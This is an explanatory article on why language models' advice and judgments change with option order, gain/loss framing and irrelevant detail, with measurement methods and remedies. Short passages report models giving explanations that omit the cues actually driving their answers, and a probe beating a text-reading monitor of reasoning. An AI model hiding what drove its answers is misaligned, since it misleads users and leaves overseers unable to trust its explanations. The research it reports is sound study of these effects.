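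A move into or out of "uncertain" can matter as much to the person asking as a reversal between "yes" and "no". A tester who counted only reversals, or threw out "uncertain" as an invalid answer, would miss these moves and report that framing hardly matters. One common move is from "uncertain" to "no". A patient considering a treatment that a doctor has recommended for a chronic condition will probably go back to the doctor after hearing "uncertain", but may drop the matter after hearing "no". In the other common move, from "yes" to "uncertain", the patient loses an endorsement that might have settled a hesitation.

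How much this matters depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A patient who isn't yet taking the treatment stays untreated after either "uncertain" or "no", unless "uncertain" prompts another appointment. "Uncertain" may amount to "no" for someone whose settlement offer expires on Friday, and to "yes" for an investor who has already half decided to back the friend's startup. The difference is clearer when software carries out a "yes", rejects a "no" and passes an "uncertain" to a member of staff. Each of the 1,301 moves from "uncertain" to "no" would then mean rejecting a case that a person would otherwise have reviewed.

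"Uncertain" is also arguably the right answer to both versions. The startup question leaves out how much the investment could earn and how badly the user would miss the money, and a 60% chance of success means little without that information. The researchers acknowledge that most of their scenarios omit the person's preferences. Their test shows that how readily the models commit to an answer depends on the wording, but it can't show which wording gets the better answer.

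The models' explanations also changed. Three people who didn't know which version they were reading rated 140 pairs of answers from 1 to 5. In the loss versions, they rated the answers as presenting the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and pushing the user more firmly towards a course of action (3.55 against 3.23). The raters did not find these answers more certain in tone, although the models' own confidence scores rose.

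### Comparing advice in free text

Most people who ask for advice get several paragraphs instead of a yes or no. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tried to measure how much such answers differ without reducing them to a list of options. They described a US-China crisis over Taiwan to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and asked each what the American president should do. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of answers. They repeated this 20 times per model.

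They made the comparison with BERTScore, which uses a small language model to turn every token of a text into a list of numbers, or vector. The vector depends on the words around the token, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about money and one about a river. BERTScore then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. With vectors $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ and $\mathbf{y}_1,\dots,\mathbf{y}_m$, all scaled to length 1, it computes

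$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is low if the second text leaves out something in the first, $P$ is low if the second text adds something, and $F_1$ combines the two. After rescaling, 1 means identical and values near 0 mean unrelated. Shrivastava and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so a higher score means less consistent answers.

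To see what the scores mean, they had GPT-4o mini answer a set of general questions and then rewrite its answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency score of 0.08, and reordering the text gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning.

All five models had higher inconsistency scores than a change of wording alone would produce, even when the prompt was identical. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference for most models. Lowering the temperature made the answers more alike, but at 0.2 the four OpenAI models still scored higher than texts with the same meaning would.

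The effect of rewording is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. But when the researchers used synonymous wordings at temperature 0, the answers varied about as much as they did with an unchanged prompt at temperature 0.2, and GPT-4's varied less. The larger effect, comparable to a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, came from prompts that changed the crisis, the country making the decision or the model's role. Those prompts are not equivalent in the sense used here, because a sensible adviser could recommend different things in different crises, as the researchers partly concede.

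It is also hard to tell from a BERTScore whether two answers give different *advice*. One pair from GPT-4 had a difference score of 0.73, about twice the average for a deliberate change of meaning. Both answers recommend going to the United Nations and talking directly with the other side. One also suggests holding back further troops and withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other suggests spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. These differences might matter in a crisis, but both plans aim to calm things down. By contrast, "take the Mill Road flat, because the commute matters more than the rent" would probably score as very similar to the same sentence about Park Street, although the advice is opposite.

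Such scores match readers' judgments only roughly. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of answers were. BERTScore correlated with their ratings at 0.71 overall, but only at 0.57 to 0.60, depending on the model, for prompts real users had written. The answers came from three small models and were mostly short. People rated general similarity of meaning, so even a score that matched their ratings perfectly might miss a difference in the one sentence that contains the recommendation.

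### Coding the answers by hand

It is usually better to extract the recommendation from each answer and then compare the recommendations. For the flats, a person could read each answer and record "Mill Road", "Park Street", "either", "it depends" or "no recommendation". All the measures above then apply. The person should not know which version each answer came from, and should have written rules for awkward cases, such as five sentences of praise for Mill Road followed by a suggestion to view both flats again.

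Two people should code at least some of the same answers. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading, because two coders who nearly always write "Mill Road" will agree most of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each coder uses each category, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

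Suppose two coders each code 85% of answers as "Mill Road" and 15% as "Park Street", and they agree on 90% of the answers. By chance alone, they would agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.745)/0.255$, or about 0.61, which is decent but much less impressive than 90%.

Coders agree only moderately about tone. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, a related measure of agreement was 0.57 for how risky an answer made the action seem and 0.42 for how certain it sounded. That is another reason to code what the answer tells the person to do.

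### Using a second model to code them

Hand coding is slow, so many testers give the job to a second model, known as a judge. But the judge may also have a position bias. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, reported tests on eight models in which the judge preferred "Response B" to "Response A" about 61% of the time. He also found that telling the judge to avoid position bias sometimes made the bias worse. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction increased the preference for the second answer by more than 5 points.

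Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects them. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders at temperature 0. They measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They switched off reasoning in the models that normally use it, including GPT-5.4, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use.

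Ties may have distorted some of these figures. A judge that declared a tenth of the pairs tied and split the rest evenly would pick the first answer 45% of the time and appear biased by 5 points. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 5.7 points. Without ties, a gap that large would require at least 11.4% of its verdicts to flip, but its reported flip rate on the same questions was 7.7%.

Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal a judge's bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was both the most biased judge in the study and the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

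A judge with little bias on one task may have much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that study, but when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same counts were 68 and 38. Judges that reason before answering can also be biased. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that on one set of preference questions DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human raters 85% of the time when the raters' preferred answer came last and 60% when it came first. On maths problems, moving the correct answer hardly affected it. Putting "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers pushed the DeepSeek models further towards the later one, so similar phrases in the advice under test could also bias the judge.

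Showing the judge one answer at a time and asking which option it recommends can reduce the danger, because there is no first or second answer to prefer. But the judge still chooses from a list of categories, and the order of that list can also affect its choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade single texts on a five-point scale, and rearranged the scale so that every grade appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%) over the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Averaging over a few random orders improved the biased judges' agreement with human ratings, and three orders gave about two-thirds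 of the improvement that ten gave.

This can create false flips. Suppose a model's advice about the flats doesn't change at all, but 10% of its answers are so vague that the judge picks the first category on its list. If the software copies the list of categories from the question, the judge sees "Mill Road, Park Street" in version 1 and "Park Street, Mill Road" in version 2. The vague answers then count as Mill Road in one version and Park Street in the other, and the test reports a flip rate of about 10%, all towards the option listed first. A fixed list removes the false flips, although the judge may still put the vague answers in the wrong category. A safer method is to include a category for answers with no clear recommendation, run the judge on every answer with the categories in two orders, and have a person settle any disagreements between the two runs.

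Random mistakes by the judge are less serious. If it misreads 5% of the answers at random, two identical recommendations will seem to differ 9.5% of the time. The repeats of identical text go through the same judge, so the baseline includes these false differences too, and subtracting it removes them. But misreadings also hide some real differences, so the result is somewhat too small. In the example, the 17 points would shrink to about 14.

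## Why models respond to order and irrelevant detail

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens through a step called *attention*. In most language models, a token can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. If a question describes the Mill Road flat before the Park Street flat, the model processes the first description without any information about Park Street, but it can use the first description when it processes the second. The order of the flats therefore affects how the model processes both descriptions. The model predicts its answer from the end of the question, which draws on both.

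*Position encodings* add a second asymmetry by making the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. The most common kind tends to favour nearby text.

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the operations in a transformer and found that only causal attention and position encoding give different results when the order changes. They changed both so that the options can draw on each other in both directions and are arranged by relevance, based on the model's own attention scores, instead of by their place in the prompt. They prove that the output is then the same in every order.

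This is strong evidence about how order affects the calculation, but it doesn't explain which option benefits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also had unmodified Qwen 1.5 models pick the better of two responses. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 29.5% of the time when the better response came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model was right 87.2% and 75.7% of the time. The smaller model favored the second response and the larger one favored the first, even though they share a basic design, so something other than the design must matter too.

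### Why early and late text count for more

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that one-way attention by itself favours early text. In an invented example with three tokens, each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer it again draws equally on the three tokens, but each of them now contains some of the first token, so the first token's share grows. The left half of the table shows how the last token's make-up changes.

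| Layers | First token | Middle token | Last token | First, half kept | Middle, half kept | Last, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% | 45% | 25% | 30% |

With enough layers, the first token's share approaches 100% whatever the text is about. Position encodings pull the other way. If the attention score falls by $m$ for every token of distance, then in a network of $t$ layers the most influential token is about

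$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. With 32 layers and $m = 0.5$, that is 49 tokens. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, and a larger $m$ shortens it.

Real models don't collapse onto the first token, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a part of the network that the proof leaves out. Each layer adds to a token's existing content instead of replacing it. In the right half of the table, every token keeps half of its previous content at each layer. By the third layer, the first token counts most, the last counts second most and the middle one counts least. This resembles language models' well-known tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long text.

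Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much each layer of several real models retains, and used the estimates to predict how strongly each part of a text influences the output. Over 30 combinations of models and texts, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the earlier theory, so the account of influence is well supported. However, an option can strongly influence the output without being preferred. Extra weight on the first option might help it if it is good and hurt it if it is bad. That would fit the earlier finding that models chose the first of two excellent paint colours and the second of two poor ones, but the connection is a guess.

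### Habits about letters and places

A model can also tend to choose a certain letter or place in the list, regardless of the options' content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) revealed this tendency by showing models only the four possible answers to each of 8,128 Ukrainian legal exam questions and having them pick one. Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked D 42% of the time and A only 8%. GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost evenly and got about half of them right, so it was evidently using the content of the options.

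Hiding the question makes most of the choices near ties, so the habits look stronger than they would in ordinary use. They can still be strong, though. On a sample of 400 questions, Sonnet 4.6 chose the right answer 12% of the time when it was listed first and 65% of the time when it was listed last.

In a 2023 study of exam questions, Chujie Zheng and colleagues traced much of this kind of bias to the letters that label the options. If that is also true of these models, replacing the letters should change the preference, but it mostly didn't. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which was 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, respectively.

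*When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen model choosing among images. When each of four images appeared once in every place, the model picked the first image 52.5% of the time, and a bias toward the first place remained when two-character codes replaced the letters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which 43 models favoured A even after the researchers shuffled the options. This could reflect a preference for the letter, but if the letters stayed in place during the shuffle, A was still at the top of the list and the models may have favoured its position.

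The letters labeling the options matter for some models. For example, changing them reversed most of Llama 2 7B's apparent moral preferences. But in these two tests from 2026, an option's position mattered more than its letter, so removing the letters probably won't eliminate the bias.

### What training could teach

Differences in training are probably why models with the same design favor different positions. Wu and colleagues showed on a small scale that training can have this effect, using tiny networks trained to find the item in a list that matched a query. When the match in the training examples was always first or last, networks with position encodings became good at finding matches at both ends of the list and worse at finding them in the middle. This pattern didn't appear when the matches were spread evenly.

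There is less evidence for large models, because outsiders rarely know what text a company trained them on. Wang, Lou and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, suggest that it favours the last option because its training examples put the conclusion at the end, after a long stretch of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, showed a similar preference. They attribute this to training data the two models share, which is plausible but untested.

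A habit of this kind can come from learning to predict text well, because a model picks up any regularity that improves its predictions. Suppose that people in the training text who compare two options choose the first-listed one 57% of the time, perhaps because writers tend to begin with their favourite. A well-calibrated predictor should then add $\ln(0.57/0.43)$, or about 0.3, to the first option's score, the same bonus as in the invented near tie at the start. This bonus improves the prediction of what a writer will choose, but it doesn't help someone who listed two flats in the order they viewed them.

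The same reasoning could explain the effects of irrelevant details. Frightened or seriously ill people may write differently from people with a minor complaint, and a model could learn that connection without learning when to ignore it. The study of patient messages offers indirect evidence. Gaps between women and men persisted after the researchers removed the gender markers, which suggests that the models' answers depended on other clues about the writer. This doesn't show that the models learned a link between typos and mild illness, which researchers could test only by changing the training text and seeing whether the advice changed.

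Models also don't simply absorb human biases from what people write. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models for six biases known from psychology. Only anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, went in the same direction as in humans. Four of the other five went in the opposite direction in all seven models, although with five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. Kraishan suggests that later training, in which developers reward answers people prefer, may have overcorrected.

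That later stage of training could also make models too responsive to detail. People who rate answers may reward one that addresses everything the user mentioned, because it can seem attentive. Users mostly mention things because they matter, so this would usually be good behaviour and would go wrong only when a detail was irrelevant. Of the four explanations, this one has the least evidence. Kraishan cites work by Itzhak and colleagues showing that training models to follow instructions can introduce biases they didn't have before, but that isn't evidence for this one. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, using questions with and without an irrelevant detail.

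All these explanations are consistent with models' choices changing most easily when the options are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, using seven open models that chose between two investment portfolios. They read the models' scores directly, so variation between repeated runs did not affect the results.

| Pair of portfolios | Average preference (gap in scores) | Share of pairs decided by place |
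|---|---|---|
| One better on both risk and return | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return, but higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Estimated to be equally attractive to the model | 1.8 | 42% |

Place decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was plainly better. This is the clearest support so far for the near-tie explanation. It is also a warning about advice, since the questions people bring to an adviser look more like the second and third rows than the first. (The portfolios kept fixed labels, A for the first and B for the second, so "place" here includes any preference for a letter.)

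### Does reasoning before answering help?

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice exams were more biased toward options in certain positions on questions that led to longer reasoning. This held in twelve of the thirteen combinations of models and tests. The models were two small ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, two ordinary ones told to reason step by step, and the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, so reasoning length accounted for between about 1% and 17% of the remaining variation in bias between questions.

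Hard questions could lead to both long reasoning and bias, so a correlation like this doesn't show that the reasoning causes the bias. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue from there. The later the cut, the more often the continuation switched to the option in the position the model favoured. For one of the small models, the rate rose from 16% to 32%. The researchers call this causal evidence, and it does suggest that something builds up as the model writes. But only long chains of reasoning can be cut late, and if those mostly come from hard questions, difficulty could explain part of the rise.

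Longer reasoning may also be a result of the bias. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a sound research design with a copy containing a planted flaw. Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. Since the content was the same, the order must have changed the length. A finding by Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *The First Impression Problem* may explain how. Reasoning models form a rough guess as soon as they receive a problem, then reason at excessive length when later steps conflict with it. If order influences the guess, it would produce more conflict on some questions, and so longer reasoning.

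Studies of other biases also show that the length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how biased its answer is. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer reasoning predicted more biased answers in Qwen3 models. In *Value Leakage*, which measured how far models' own values skew their estimates, longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models outside the Qwen family. *Value Leakage* warns against concluding that longer reasoning reduced the bias, because models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured.

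Changing the amount of reasoning while keeping the questions the same is more informative. Kraishan did this with 30 management scenarios and 12,350 requests, limiting reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in something that should not affect the decision, such as an arbitrary number or whether the wording emphasized gains or losses. The study did not test option order.

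More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias in any model. Reasoning models shifted their answers by 3% of the answer scale more than versions or close relatives that answered directly, with a margin of error from 1% less to 7% more. The typical shift was around a quarter of the scale, so any benefit from reasoning on these scenarios is likely too small to be useful.

The study is weaker evidence about long reasoning than its token limits suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 used on average about 620 of the 8,192 tokens allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three non-zero settings, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 didn't keep to the limits at all. A current model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens might behave differently.

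Buchanan and Foster tested whether reasoning changes the effect of option order in four small models choosing between portfolios. They estimated how much an option's score rose when it was listed first, as option A.

| Model | Answering directly | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 |

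In an exact tie at temperature 1, a model would choose the first option 54% of the time with a bonus of 0.17 and 93% of the time with a bonus of 2.63. However, the estimated bonus can grow without order deciding more of the choices. Once a model has argued for one option, its score for that option may be far above the other, whatever the reason, and all the gaps between scores then grow. The reversal in Qwen 3 8B may also have little to do with reasoning, because a different sample of portfolios gave −0.97 when the model answered directly.

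### Why the full DeepSeek-R1 did well

However, the full DeepSeek-R1 had very little position bias in *More Thinking, More Bias*. Its overall score was 0.019, though it rose to 0.071 among the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. If the overall score is a simple average, that quarter accounts for over 90% of the bias, and the other three average about 0.002. Reasoning can also help in other tests on factual material. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, when reasoning models answered questions about sets of documents, their accuracy varied less with the position of the relevant document.

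The findings are consistent with each other if reasoning reduces the effect of order when it can settle the question. A strong model can usually work out the answer to an exam question, so even if it was unsure at first, order no longer changes its choice. The few questions it can't work out remain close, and they also produce the longest reasoning. A small model fails to settle many more of them. Preference questions may have no answer to work out, so even a strong model can stay near a tie. In the judging tests described earlier, order hardly affected DeepSeek-R1 on maths problems but mattered a good deal on preference questions.

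When reasoning doesn't settle a question, it may even strengthen these effects. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and tracked the model's leaning as it reasoned. Reasoning made the model more confident in whichever answer it already leaned towards. The difference between the two prompts stayed small when the model leaned the same way on both, but grew into a confident disagreement when it leaned opposite ways. The study is about fairness, but the same process could turn a slight lean towards the first-listed flat into a firm recommendation. If so, reasoning should leave fewer flips on exam questions and more confident flips on close personal decisions. Running the same model with and without reasoning on both kinds of question, in both orders, would test this.

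### Why the explanation leaves out the order

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to answer A to new questions, even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but reasoning models have a similar problem. Kraishan cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models usually didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers. Most of the free-text answers also left out the drug advertisements described earlier.

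When a model's explanation leaves out the effect of option order, the omission need not be deliberate. The model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and people rarely write that they chose a flat because it came first in a list. Identifying the effect of order also requires comparing the model's answer with the one it would have given with the options reversed, and a model that has received only one version can't make that comparison.

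Part of what determines a model's choice can also be present inside the model before it can be read in the written reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict a small reasoning model's final answer from the numbers inside the network. Throughout the reasoning, the probe predicted the answer more accurately than a monitor that read only the text.

A model's explanation of its choice can be accurate even if it leaves out the effect of option order. *Tampered ML* looked at pairs in which a judge model picked the sound research design in one order but not in the other. When the stronger models chose correctly in these pairs, their explanations identified the planted flaw more than 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's did so 92% of the time. So the models had good reasons for their correct choices, but whether they found those reasons or acted on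 them depended on the order. Someone checking one of these explanations would find an accurate description of a real flaw, but could not tell from it that the same model had chosen the flawed design when the order was reversed.

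## Ways to reduce the sensitivity and what each costs

Asking a model again with the options reversed will often show that their order decided its answer, which the model's explanation won't show. Anyone can do this with one more request in a new conversation. If the answers differ, the model probably has no firm preference, and the user can add facts or decide on other grounds. Two matching answers are weaker evidence of a firm preference than they seem, because in the invented near tie described at the start, answers to opposite orders match 49% of the time. If the user asks twice in each order, all four answers match only 12% of the time.

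Reversing a list of thirty films is less useful, because the ranking will almost certainly change somewhere. Bito and colleagues tried two remedies for long lists on Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, they merged three rankings of the same films, each from a different shuffle. In the second, they asked the model for a single favourite, removed it and asked again until no films remained. Agreement between the rankings from a list and from its reverse, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.47 for ordinary ranking, 0.48 for merged rankings and 0.69 for picking one film at a time.

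The result for merging is puzzling, because a ranking built from random shuffles shouldn't depend on the starting order. Merging did improve the other measure, agreement between rankings from different shuffles, from 0.51 to 0.68. Picking one item at a time takes about thirty requests and had a mixed effect on quality. The share of a user's three favourites that reached the top five rose from 43% to 50% for films but fell from 53% to 44% for books.

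### Changing the question

Removing irrelevant text works because a detail that the model never receives can't affect its answer. Copying a question into a new chat, for example, removes unrelated earlier exchanges, which disrupted GPT-5.4 more than other filler did. But it is hard to know what to remove. A patient would delete a drug advertisement but might not think to delete a company's name, and deleting a frightened remark could remove a symptom. Some details also leave traces in the remaining text, as gender did in the patient messages. A second model could remove the irrelevant text, but it might drop or alter a fact that matters, as models sometimes did when they rewrote questions for consistency tests.

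Framing effects can be reduced more dependably, by always stating both chances. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested a standard form that does this, such as a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. Across GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of gain-loss pairs with different recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. It could hardly have fallen further, since recommendations differed 7.1% of the time even when the same prompt was repeated.

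This success was close to guaranteed, because the standard form turns the gain version and the loss version into the same sentence. Converting the probabilities removes the difference, but the models may be as sensitive to framing as before. The standard sentence also puts the positive outcome first, and the researchers didn't test the opposite order. Someone who always uses this form will get steadier advice, but it could still be consistently too hopeful or too cautious.

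Telling the models to make the correction themselves worked less well. In the same study, models instructed to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative wording still gave different recommendations for 22.8% of pairs.

Instructions about position can backfire. Padolsey's instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second answer in one format, and a previously more balanced test became lopsided, with option A winning only 26.6% of the time. This may be partly because a model that sees only one version of the question can't tell which way to compensate. Adding worked examples to the prompt is a common way to improve answers, but in a medical exam test reported in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), it led a model to choose option A for 76% of questions, when A was correct for 32.2%. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" are safer. They reduced the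 bias by 4 to 7 percentage points in Padolsey's tests, though a noticeable preference often remained.

A user can remove the effect of option order by describing each option in a new conversation and asking for a score out of 100. This takes one request per option, plus repeats, because a difference of two points between flats could easily be variation between runs. Padolsey recommends separate scoring for rankings, but his own results show that scores can change with the number and order of the criteria. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, and 4 out of 5 when it scored several criteria together. Clarity scores also fell by about 3.5% when that criterion came last. The wording of the request should therefore be identical for every option.

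### Order averaging

Someone who builds an application on top of a model can automate the repeated questions. In *order averaging*, the software asks the same question in several option orders and combines the answers. A *majority vote* counts which option the model picks most often. *Averaged probabilities* use more information. If $p_s(a)$ is the probability that the model gives option $a$ in order $s$, then over $m$ orders

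$$\bar{p}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} p_s(a)$$

and the software recommends the option with the highest average. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented choice among three flats:

| Order of the list | Mill Road | Park Street | Dock Lane | Model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill, Park, Dock | 48% | 42% | 10% | Mill Road |
| Park, Dock, Mill | 12% | 78% | 10% | Park Street |
| Dock, Mill, Park | 48% | 42% | 10% | Mill Road |
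| Average | 36% | 54% | 10% | Park Street |

Mill Road wins the vote by two to one because a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one, while Park Street wins on average probability. Some of the 78% Park Street got in one order may come from being listed first, but each flat was first once, so all three had the same chance to benefit.

Each order takes one request, so two options need two requests. With $K$ options, rotating the list takes $K$ requests and using every possible order takes $K!$, which is 120 for five options. The requests can run at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer, but the developer pays for all of them.

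The result is completely independent of the user's order only if the software uses all $K!$ orders or first sorts the options, for example alphabetically. Sorting alone would need only one request and would stop reordering from causing flips, because the model would always receive the same text. But any position bias would then favour the same option every time. If the model favoured the first option, for example, Mill Road would have an advantage over Park Street for every user. Sorting the list and then rotating it keeps the result independent of the user's order and puts each option in every position equally often.

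Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured how much rotation helps two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on four-option questions. Averaging over four orders raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger one. Most of the gain came from adding the second order. To see how much sensitivity remained, they also rotated the list backwards and compared the two averages. These gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, compared with flip rates of 42% and 28% for single orders. Rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other, which may explain some of the remaining flips.

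Voting and averaging gave similar accuracy, but slightly more answers still changed after voting. For a compressed copy of the smaller model, 33% of answers changed after voting, 31% after averaging probabilities and 27% after averaging their logarithms.

Averaging also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. With a single order, the smaller model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. After averaging, its average probability was 58% and its accuracy was 55%. Answers were more likely to be right when the orders agreed, so an application should tell the user when they disagreed instead of showing only the winning answer. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining orders reduced flips partly by settling on the same wrong option.

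### When every option gets the same number of votes

Yin and colleagues object that averaging doesn't always recover the option the model prefers. If the model always picks whichever option is listed first, each option wins once and the result is a tie, even if it prefers one of them. Shuffling the list doesn't help either, since it only randomises which option benefits from its position.

The objection holds for votes but is much weaker for averaged probabilities. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the compressed Qwen3-0.6B was asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. In all four orders it picked whichever option was listed as A, so each option got one vote. Averaging the probabilities still gave flashlights and extra batteries 38%, ahead of 24% for the runner-up, because that option kept more of its probability when it moved down the list.

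The invented near tie shows why this works. A's lead over B is 0.4 with A first and −0.2 with B first, so the average lead is

$$\frac{0.4 + (-0.2)}{2} = 0.1$$

which is exactly the preference that came from the content. The pull of 0.3 towards first place helps A in one order and B in the other, so it cancels out. It would not cancel if one option gained more from going first than the other did.

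The practical problem is getting the probabilities. *GYROval* concludes that for hosted models that return only text, reordering is the only workable remedy. Even where probabilities are available, if the model reasons before answering, they are a poor guide to how close the choice was before the reasoning began. The alternative is sampling, for which Yin and colleagues recommend asking the question many times in both orders at a higher temperature and counting the answers.

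A tester might need about 100 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 64% preference, such as Claude 3 Haiku's for Pale Linen, and about 540 to have the same chance of detecting a 56% preference. A company that compares the same two suppliers every month might consider that worthwhile. For one person choosing a flat, a preference too weak to show up in twenty answers is probably best treated as a tie.

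Yin and colleagues also suggest treating a strong preference for the first option listed as a sign that both options are good, and a strong preference for the last as a sign that both are poor. This would need calibration for each model.

### Correcting for place and training on shuffled lists

People with access to a model's probabilities or weights have more choices. *Position correction* first estimates how much the model favours each position, by asking a small sample of questions with the options in several orders so that their content averages out. It then divides each option's probability by the average share for its position and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the first of two options gets 60% on average, but 70% on a new question. Dividing gives 0.70/0.60 ≈ 1.17 for the first option and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for the second, so the first option's corrected probability is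 about 61%.

The method takes little computation, but it assumes that each position has the same effect on every question. When the effect reverses between strong and weak options, as it did in Yin and colleagues' résumé tests, a single correction will be wrong for at least one group.

A developer can also train the model on shuffled lists, so that an option's position doesn't help predict the right answer. This adds nothing to the cost of each answer. It discourages the model from relying on position, but can't guarantee that order no longer matters.

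### Tree attention

*Tree attention* removes the effect of order by changing which parts of the text the model can combine. Instead of letting later options draw on earlier ones, it treats the options as separate branches growing from the same question:

1. The model processes the question and any background facts in the usual way.
2. It processes each option separately. The words in "Park Street, £900" can draw on the question and on earlier words in that option, but not on anything in the Mill Road option.
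3. Every option gets the same starting position. If the question ends at token 40, both flats start at token 41, so the position encoding can't reveal which came first in the list.
4. A final token draws on the question and all the options. The model compares this token with the end of each option to produce a score, and converts the scores into probabilities.

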